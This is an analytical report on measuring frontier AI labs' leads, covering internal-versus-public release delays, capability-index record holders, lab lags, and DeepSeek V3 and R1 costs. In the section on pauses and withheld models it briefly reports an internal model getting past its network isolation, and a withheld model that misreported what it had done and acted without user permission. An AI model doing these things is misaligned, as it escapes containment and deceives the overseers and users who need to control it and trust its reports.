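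Counting from the end of the leader's training makes its lead look even longer. Llama 3.1 405B's lag behind GPT-4 grows from 16 months to 23 when counted this way. But this compares OpenAI's training date with Meta's release date, and Meta must also have finished its model some time before releasing it.

A fair comparison uses the same kind of date on both sides. If the leader waits *L* months between first internal use and public release, and the follower waits *F* months, then:

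internal lag = public lag + *L* − *F*

If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months to release its model while the follower waits one month, the internal lag is six months. Swapping the two waits reduces the internal lag to two months.

DeepMind's paper on Gopher came out 19 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier and OpenAI about four. Without those delays, the lag would have been about 19 + 4 − 9 = 14 months, so the publication dates made DeepMind look about five months further behind than it was.

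### Why the delays differ

A developer needs a working model before outsiders can test it, so records of outside safety testing give a minimum for the delay between having a model and releasing it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates. Its author compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the entries. METR received o1-preview 9 days before release and GPT-5 28 days before. AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 began 7 days before release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before release, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, began work on GPT-5.5 21 days before.

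These minimums can be far too low. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the work already existed under the name Q*. The nine days of outside testing give almost no information about that period. But the work in November 2023 was an early research result, not a finished o1, so ten months may overstate how long OpenAI had the released level of capability.

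Commercial pressure usually shortens the delay before release. Buck and Anders argue that competition now pushes laboratories to release models soon after training and testing, and that OpenAI probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again. They expect a company with a clear lead to wait longer, because it could keep its best model for its own research at little commercial risk. The delay would then grow with the lead, so public release dates would become less reliable as the lead became more important.

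Laws can also lengthen the wait. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, points out that some rules apply when a developer releases a model but not when its staff start using it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. According to the essay, the American government intervened more directly in 2026 by placing export controls on Fable and restricting the release of GPT-5.6.

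Very little is publicly known about how long Chinese developers hold their models before release. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the real lead, but gives no data. That month would raise Kimi K3's lag on the ECI to between 5.4 and 6.3 months.

Epoch AI's table includes announcement dates for some Chinese models. For GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, the publication date is also the release date. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a publication date 19 days before the release of the version Epoch AI tested. These dates suggest that Chinese developers announce models only shortly before release, but they do not show how long employees at Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba had already been using the models.

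### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Pausing training and withholding a finished model affect the measured lead differently. A pause delays the capability itself, so the real lead shrinks. Withholding a model keeps it out of public comparisons but doesn't change the developer's internal capability.

unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model got past its network isolation. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on those models. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

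OpenAI had planned to release the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

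OpenAI released its next public Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If it was the first public model to reach GPT-6.1 Astra's level, that level became public 17 to 47 days later than it would have with an October release. Any lag later measured at that level will be shorter by the same amount. If another laboratory had already released an equally capable model, OpenAI's decision did not affect the frontier.

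A slow release can have the same effect for a shorter time. In July 2026, Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up on some tests. scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, and argued that nobody would have spoken of catching up if those two models had been public. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began the staged rollout of GPT-6 Astra two days later. If scaling01 was right, both companies had better models in July than the public could use, and had them for more than a month before release. Neither company has confirmed when training ended.

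AI developers may keep more of their models internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that both companies had models that some staff thought too dangerous to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Exame notes that neither had announced a general halt to releases.

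Researchers interviewed before these events already considered such a change likely. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a laboratory keeps its large model and sells cheaper ones distilled from it. The public models would then have release dates, but their scores would understate the laboratory's internal capability.

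### Estimates of the delay between internal and public models

There are few estimates of the usual delay, and they measure different things.

Buck and Anders put the value of inside knowledge at 2.5 months. This is Buck's guess at how far into the future he would need to see, as an outsider, to learn as much that is useful for AI safety as he would by joining a frontier laboratory. The median view among the laboratory staff he asked was similar. The figure does not estimate how long laboratories hold models before release, because it covers safety methods and company politics as well as new models, and because Buck already hears a good deal from people inside. Buck and Anders think that employees now learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than everyone else.

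In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton measured capability instead. Using a METR chart of Anthropic's internal and public models, he calculated the gap between the best of each for every day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and 5.4 points when he allowed for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

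Brinton's gap equals 4.3 months at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, assuming an AECI point is about equal to an ECI point. But Anthropic was improving faster than the frontier as a whole. scaling01 put Anthropic's rate at 18 points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it, which makes the gap 3.3 and 2.4 months, respectively.

Brinton's period begins when Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's staff and includes the months when the company withheld it from the public, so the average may be unusually high. It also covers only one laboratory. Its main advantage is that METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, a much clearer event than the end of training.

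An older estimate of the delay between training and release rests on a remark by Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. He did not make clear whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. The delay was roughly 2 to 5 months if he meant the June version, or 6 to 9 months if he meant the October one.

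Most of these figures fall between one and nine months, but they do not support a typical value, let alone a trend. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* claims that every major model spends months inside its developer's laboratory before release. Buck and Anders think the wait has become short. The claims may differ partly because one writer counts the wait from early training and another from the end of testing.

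### Whether public comparisons understate the lead

scaling01 thinks they do, because American laboratories hold back their most capable models and test them for longer. Results from unreleased models support the first part of the argument. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, according to Yeni Şafak. If no public model could do the same, both companies were further ahead in mathematics than public scores showed.

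But such results do not show how many months ahead a developer is. They come from one field, and the laboratories choose which ones to publish. A developer may also use far more compute on a proof than it could use on each customer's question.

The opposing view is that an internal model is often unfinished. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 for months after August 2022, and GPT-6.1 Astra was too unreliable to sell. Followers have unreleased models too, and the formula subtracts their delay from the leader's. For Mythos Preview, using the restricted release date makes the measured lag 42 days too short if followers release their models immediately, correct if they also wait 42 days, and about seven weeks too long if they wait three months.

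The reason for measuring a lead determines how much it matters that a model is unfinished. An unreliable model may still speed up a laboratory's own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore separates models that do sensitive work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, from models that are merely unreleased. The relevant date is first internal use for research advantages, general release for customers, and the release of weights for anyone worried that a capability will spread beyond its developer's control.

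Public comparisons probably understated the American lead at times in 2026. The available evidence is not enough to determine by how much, because it includes almost nothing about Chinese developers' internal capabilities.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can see announcements, releases and downloadable weights, and can test any model they can use. They depend on the developer for information about earlier stages of development. Even when a laboratory publicises an unreleased system, it may be impossible to score the system on a capability index. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

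Regulators have a similar problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. Without closer oversight, regulators cannot get the information they would need to know what to ask for. The law also doesn't clearly separate research from deployment, so a company may be able to treat a model that its staff use every day as exempt research.

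System cards, developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks, would be more useful if they always gave the date of first internal use. Anthropic gave this date for Mythos Preview. The evidence for other models is less direct, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says only that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 appear to have been in internal use before release. The date would be most useful with a score for the version employees had that day, since later versions may be better.

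Evaluators inside a laboratory could supply both without waiting for a release. They could publish charts like METR's chart of Anthropic's models, and similar charts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind would let readers compare the three developers' internal capabilities.

According to Buck and Anders, SB 53 already requires companies to report every three months to the California Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. Because these reports are about risk, they may not contain the dates and scores needed to measure a lead.

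A rule on internal use could also limit the delay before release. Amodei has proposed that a laboratory wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to require that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days first. Under Patel's rule, outsiders could test every such model before it was used to help build its successor, although the laboratory could still use it for other work before releasing it.

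If only American companies disclosed when they began using their models internally, analysts might date American models from first internal use and Chinese models from release. This would exaggerate the American lead by however long the Chinese developers had waited to release their models. scaling01 avoided this problem by dating Mythos Preview to 7 April, partly because nobody knew when the other models had come into internal use.

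## The lead among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind since GPT-3

Among publicly available models, OpenAI's have led for most of the time since it published GPT-3 in May 2020. Its first serious rivals, Google and DeepMind, had stronger models than GPT-3 but kept them in-house. The two worked separately until 2023, when Google merged its main AI team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, first achieved the highest score on the ECI in February 2024.

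### Unreleased rivals, 2020 to early 2023

No common index covers this whole period. The standard ECI leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark scores. For its study of the acceleration in AI progress, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and scored some of these models, but only those from December 2021 onward, which excludes GPT-3.

DeepMind's Gopher scored 104 and Google's GLaM 109, both in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 111 in March 2022, and Google's PaLM scored 115 in April. Nobody outside the two laboratories could use these models. The best model OpenAI offered customers at the start of 2022 was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It scored 105, which made it about as capable as Gopher and put it 4 points below GLaM.

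GPT-3.5 scored 119, and Epoch AI dates it to 15 March 2022. If that date applies to the version that was scored, OpenAI was ahead of even the unreleased models before PaLM appeared. But OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, and RedMonk dates the model's result on GSM8K, an early test, to December 2022. If the version that scored 119 came from late 2022, PaLM was ahead for several months.

The scores are too uncertain to settle the order, since PaLM's 90 per cent interval runs from 99 to 119 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122. Cottier's finding that DeepMind finished Gopher only seven months after GPT-3 came out is better evidence for the beginning of the period. It does not prove that DeepMind was ahead, because OpenAI may also have had something better than GPT-3 by then.

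### GPT-4's year in front

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model beat its ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 held the next longest lead, at 98 days.

GPT-4's rivals were well behind in 2023. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Anthropic's best 2023 model is 5 points below GPT-4 and Google's is 9 points below. The frontier was rising by about 6 points a year at the time, so a 5-point gap amounted to about ten months of progress.

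It is uncertain when GPT-4 lost its lead, so the lead may not have lasted 352 days. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and GPT-4's 90 per cent interval is 9 points wide. If the March version of GPT-4 was no better than the June version, which scored 4 points lower, then OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo overtook it in November 2023. OpenAI would still have been ahead of other companies until Claude 3 Opus, so OpenAI's lead of about a year is more certain than GPT-4's.

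### Record holders since February 2024

The table lists every model that had the highest ECI score on its release, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Company | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 34 |
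| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 58 |
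| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 49 |
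| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | at least 84 |

o1 has 104 days here instead of 98 because this table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later than Epoch AI's earlier count did.

In that earlier count, from July 2026, 17 models had led since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times", which could be taken to mean 17 changes of company, but Epoch AI was counting models. In the table above, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI beat its own record the other eight times.

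OpenAI led for 668 of the 915 days (73 per cent) between the release of Claude 3 Opus and 1 September 2026. Anthropic led for 208 days and Google for 39. A typical model lost the record within two months, but OpenAI as a company held it for three unbroken runs of about six to seven months each.

The most recent change in which company leads depends on the edition of the index. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0, so OpenAI had kept the lead. The September edition put Fable 5 ahead. If restricted releases were counted, Claude Mythos Preview, with scaling01's estimated score of 161, would have put Anthropic in front on 7 April 2026, two months before Fable 5.

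The table ends before the autumn releases. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, the record later reached 174 and has moved between laboratories 12 times since GPT-4. That may mean it moved three more times after June, but the site's scores do not match the table exactly. The site lists GPT-4's starting score as 122, which is the score of the June 2023 version.

Most of the leads are within the error bars. The new model's whole 90 per cent interval is above its predecessor's in only two of the 17 changes, those to o1-mini and o1. This is a strict test, because two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. A milder test treats the errors as independent and requires a 95 per cent chance that the new model is better. The change to Gemini 3 Pro also passes this test, but the other 14 do not.

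If a model lost the lead only when a later model's whole interval was above its own, seven models would have led up to September 2026: GPT-4, o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-4 would have led for 18 months instead of one year. The lead would have passed from OpenAI to Google and back, and Anthropic would never have held it. This rule probably makes the lead look too stable, because the scores share some of their error. Epoch AI expects that a significance test would lengthen several of the leads only moderately.

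### Different measures, different leaders

Up to November 2025, Anthropic led for much more of the time on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, than on the ECI. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's results, OpenAI held the record for 15 months after GPT-4's release, because Claude 3 Opus did not beat GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the record in June 2024, and Anthropic regained it four times by November 2025, once for only two days. On the ECI, Anthropic never led between September 2024 and June 2026.

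In late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon in the METR data, at 289 minutes. The METR data do not include Gemini 3 Pro, so the two models cannot be compared directly on time horizon. Among earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4 on the ECI but had a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 86 for Claude Opus 4. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predict. The METR figures are very uncertain, however. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's best model at the time, runs from 75 to 348.

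On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve without instructions, every model scored below 1 per cent at first. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, according to R&D World, although an OpenAI model led the ECI at the time. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent using an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. A rival tested without such an adapter would be at a disadvantage, so the score can't measure OpenAI's lead.

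Rankings can change even between versions of the same index. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its Intelligence Index, at about 40 per cent of Fable's cost per task. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on an older version, 4.1.1, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 and Astra is fourth, behind three Anthropic models. Astra scores 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the newer version, but only 0.3 points higher on the older one.

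User-preference rankings are a separate kind of evidence. WebDev Arena, for example, ranks models by how often people prefer the websites they build to those built by another model. Epoch AI leaves such rankings out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1. The table of record holders therefore doesn't account for how much people enjoy using a company's models.

### How far each laboratory has trailed

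The table shows how long each company took to match three of OpenAI's record holders, which is a simple measure of its lag. The time runs from the OpenAI model's release to the company's first model with an equal or higher ECI score. The table includes Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

| Company | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.6 months | 5.1 months | 6.0 months |
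| Google | 14.0 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
| xAI | 21.0 months | 6.7 months | 6.4 months |
| Meta | 16.3 months | 15.7 months | 8.0 months |

Every company matched GPT-5 in at most about half the time it had needed to match GPT-4. Some of these figures are fragile. Claude Opus 4.5 missed GPT-5's score by 0.03 points, and Anthropic's lag would have been 3.6 months if the model had matched it. xAI's 21 months may be too long, because the only scored version of Grok-2 is from December 2024.

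Comparing each company's best score with the frontier's trend line shows how the company's position changed between releases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on 24 November 2025. Epoch AI's trend line had reached that level in early August, so Anthropic was 3.7 months behind. It was 6.1 months behind by 5 February 2026, when it released its next model, which was better. The next table gives the shortest and longest distances between 16 April 2025 and 1 September 2026.

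| Company | Closest to the trend | Farthest behind | On 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3 months ahead (April 2026) | 4.0 months (December 2025) | 3.0 months behind |
| Anthropic | 0.4 months ahead (June 2026) | 6.5 months (September 2025) | 2.3 months behind |
| Google | 0.9 months behind (November 2025) | 8.3 months (August 2026) | 6.8 months behind |
| xAI | 1.7 months behind (July 2025) | 9.3 months (July 2026) | 7.7 months behind |
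| Meta | 5.9 months behind (April 2026) | 18.8 months (April 2026) | 8.5 months behind |

All five companies were behind the trend line on 1 September because the line, which is extrapolated after 9 June, kept rising while no model beat Claude Fable 5. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored below the start of the trend line, so the company's longest distance is instead measured from the first record holder that beat that model.

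xAI came closest to the lead with Grok 4 in July 2025. It scored 0.6 points less than the record holder, o3-pro, and its METR time horizon of 110 minutes was the longest of any model for almost four weeks. xAI then released nothing better for seven months, while the frontier rose by about 9 points. Grok 4.20 recovered part of that distance in February 2026, but Grok 4.3 Beta, two months later, scored 3 points lower than Grok 4.20. With Grok 4.6 in August, xAI was about 6 points below the record.

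Meta's position changed even more. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was only 1 point below the record. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points below, and Meta had no better model in the index for the next year. Muse Spark then raised Meta's best score by almost 20 points in April 2026, which cut its lag behind the frontier from nearly 19 months to 6. The next two versions of Muse Spark did not narrow the gap, and by September Meta was 7 points below the record. A laboratory with enough money can evidently recover from far behind to within about six months of the frontier, but neither xAI nor Meta has ever held the ECI record.

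### Near-equality or staggered releases

Record holders change quickly, which could mean that the leading laboratories are almost equal. The Decoder interprets this as much fiercer competition, though it adds that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out. The shorter times to match GPT-5 support this view.

But the turnover also depends on when laboratories release their models. The frontier rises by almost 2 points in seven weeks, the median time that a model holds the record. A laboratory six weeks behind can therefore take the record by releasing its model seven weeks after the leader's. It loses the record when the leader releases its next model, even if the gap between them has not changed.

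A developer's frequent releases also shorten its rivals' measured leads. OpenAI set four records between December 2025 and April 2026. If it had released nothing in those months until GPT-5.5 Pro, Google would have led until 5 February and Anthropic from then until 23 April, for two and a half months each, even though OpenAI would have had the same capability in April.

Comparing models released at nearly the same time is fairer, because neither developer has had longer to improve. The conversions from points to time below use the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

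- In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 5.6 points higher, which is worth almost five months.
- In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 within 11 days. Gemini 3 Pro was about 3 points ahead of both, or less than three months.
- On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. The OpenAI model scored 1.2 points higher, worth about one month.
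- In July 2026, xAI and Meta released new models within a day of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scored about 7 points less, or roughly six months.

These pairs are not perfectly matched either, because Claude Opus 4.1 was a small update and GPT-5.1 was not OpenAI's best model at the time. Still, they suggest that Anthropic was several months behind OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and had almost caught up by early 2026.

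By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best scores were less than 1 point apart. But OpenAI's best score came from a Pro model, which uses more computing power for each answer. When Claude Fable 5 was released, it scored 3.8 points higher than OpenAI's best non-Pro model, a lead of about three months. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the gap to 1.4 points a month later.

On 1 July 2024, the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 3 points of one another, but two years later Google was almost 8 points behind Anthropic. A few weeks' difference in release dates cannot explain a gap of that size. A longer wait for a larger Google model might, since all the Gemini models added to the index between late February and September 2026 belonged to the smaller Flash line. One of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reduced the gap to about 5 points in August.

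## DeepSeek V3 and R1 as a test of the estimates

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. The attention that followed R1 caused Nvidia's share price to fall by about 17 per cent. Several people had estimated the lead shortly before the two releases, and others drew conclusions in the weeks after, so both can be checked against later results.

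### Judgements made before R1

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. A month later, a commentator judged that DeepSeek was not yet "at the level of OpenAI or Google". The day after R1 came out, the same writer said in The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025) that either this judgment had been wrong or DeepSeek had moved very quickly since December. DeepSeek itself claimed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed comparably to leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

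Only Epoch AI gave a length of time, a year. Both DeepSeek models trailed by less than that, though V3 was close, at 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus in yaroslavvb's data. Epoch AI's figure described older models such as Llama 3.1 and was not a forecast.

### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 20 of 22 benchmarks, which suggests a lag of at most 7.5 months. It also beat the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 2.1 months before V3, on 16 of the 22. But nine of those 16 wins were in mathematics, competitive programming or Chinese. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark closest to ordinary software work, Claude scored 50.8 per cent and V3 scored 42.0.

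V3's score of 59.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond also fills a gap in the earlier time-to-match table. V3 passed the 55 per cent level 6.2 months after the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if DeepSeek's own score is comparable with Epoch AI's.

V3's strength in mathematics came partly from R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write training examples for V3. Training an older model on such examples raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore had some version of R1 before 26 December, less than three and a half months after OpenAI released o1-preview. That version may have been weaker than the one DeepSeek later published.

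### R1 against o1-preview, o1 and o3

R1's lag depends heavily on which OpenAI model it is measured against.

| OpenAI model | Date | Time until R1's release | Lag once a Chinese open-weight model reached that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months | 4.3 months (R1) |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months | 5.3 to 7.2 months (R1's May update or a July model from Alibaba) |
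| o3, from announcement | 20 December 2024 | 1.0 month | 13.2 months (Kimi K2.5) |
| o3, from release | 16 April 2025 | not yet released | 9.4 months (Kimi K2.5) |

The 4.3 months comes from the LessWrong data. It is less clear whether R1 also matched the full o1. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores for both models on 11 measures. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (January 2025), Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on six of them and called the two models comparable for most uses. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be better overall, because developers tend to publish results that favour their own models.

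The margins support that expectation. R1's five wins were all by 2.5 points or less, while o1 led by 17 points on SimpleQA (a test of factual knowledge), 8 on a programming test and 4 on GPQA Diamond.

R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. That is about 3 points above o1-mini, which came out on the same day as o1-preview, and 3 points below o1. (The OpenAI scores are from the September 2026 edition.) R1 was therefore 1.1 months behind counting from o1's release, 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini's, and 2.9 months behind by linear interpolation between the two.

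OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it when R1 came out, so comparisons of released models left it out. If the December version of o3 was as good as the one released in April, the best American model was about 7 points ahead of R1, or about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained both models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023 and that has slower connections to other chips than the H100. The company calculated its costs by assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

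| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
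| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. Cottier estimated that experiments and failed runs raised the compute cost of GPT-3 and OPT-175B about fourfold. The same ratio would put V3 at roughly $20 million. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

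DeepSeek's reported cost for the final run fits the model's design, although some people suspected that even this figure was understated. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^15 low-precision FLOP a second. At that speed, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the reported pretraining time, so they ran at about 23 per cent of their peak.

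Epoch AI thought this was low and was puzzled that the run had cost so much. Its explanation was that V3 splits its parameters into many small "experts" on different chips, so the chips spend a lot of time exchanging data. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to V3's better algorithms.

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, relying on a guess at how many answers DeepSeek sampled during reinforcement learning. The later, peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper put the cost at $294,000. Epoch AI's table still lists a total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which is roughly V3's compute plus the January estimate for R1's additional training. If chip utilization was the same as in V3's training, the $294,000 figure implies a total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

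### The case that the lead had nearly gone

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) described R1 as competitive with OpenAI's models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. A post on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, said that Chinese open models had caught up with American closed ones and might soon take the lead.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks were not the only good evidence for this view. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. Chatbot Arena users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, against OpenAI's $60, but Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, so it is weak evidence about which company had the better technology.

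### The case that V3 was on trend

Amodei's late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described V3 as "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". This figure covers only V3 and compares training dates, though people often quote it as an estimate of how far China was behind. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it. By release date, V3 came 6.2 months after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

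The main argument of the essay is about cost:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have become three to four times cheaper by the time of V3.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by an amount that Amodei put at a factor of two in training cost.
3. A cost about eight times lower was therefore normal.

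Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with eight times V3's cost, or $45 million. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, also about eight times V3's total, but rates that estimate as speculative.

The argument also depends on two guesses. If costs fell only threefold a year, the normal saving would be about sixfold and V3 would be slightly cheaper than expected. If they fell 1.7-fold a year, the rate Amodei's team had measured in 2020, V3 would be much cheaper than expected. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because he headed a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls.

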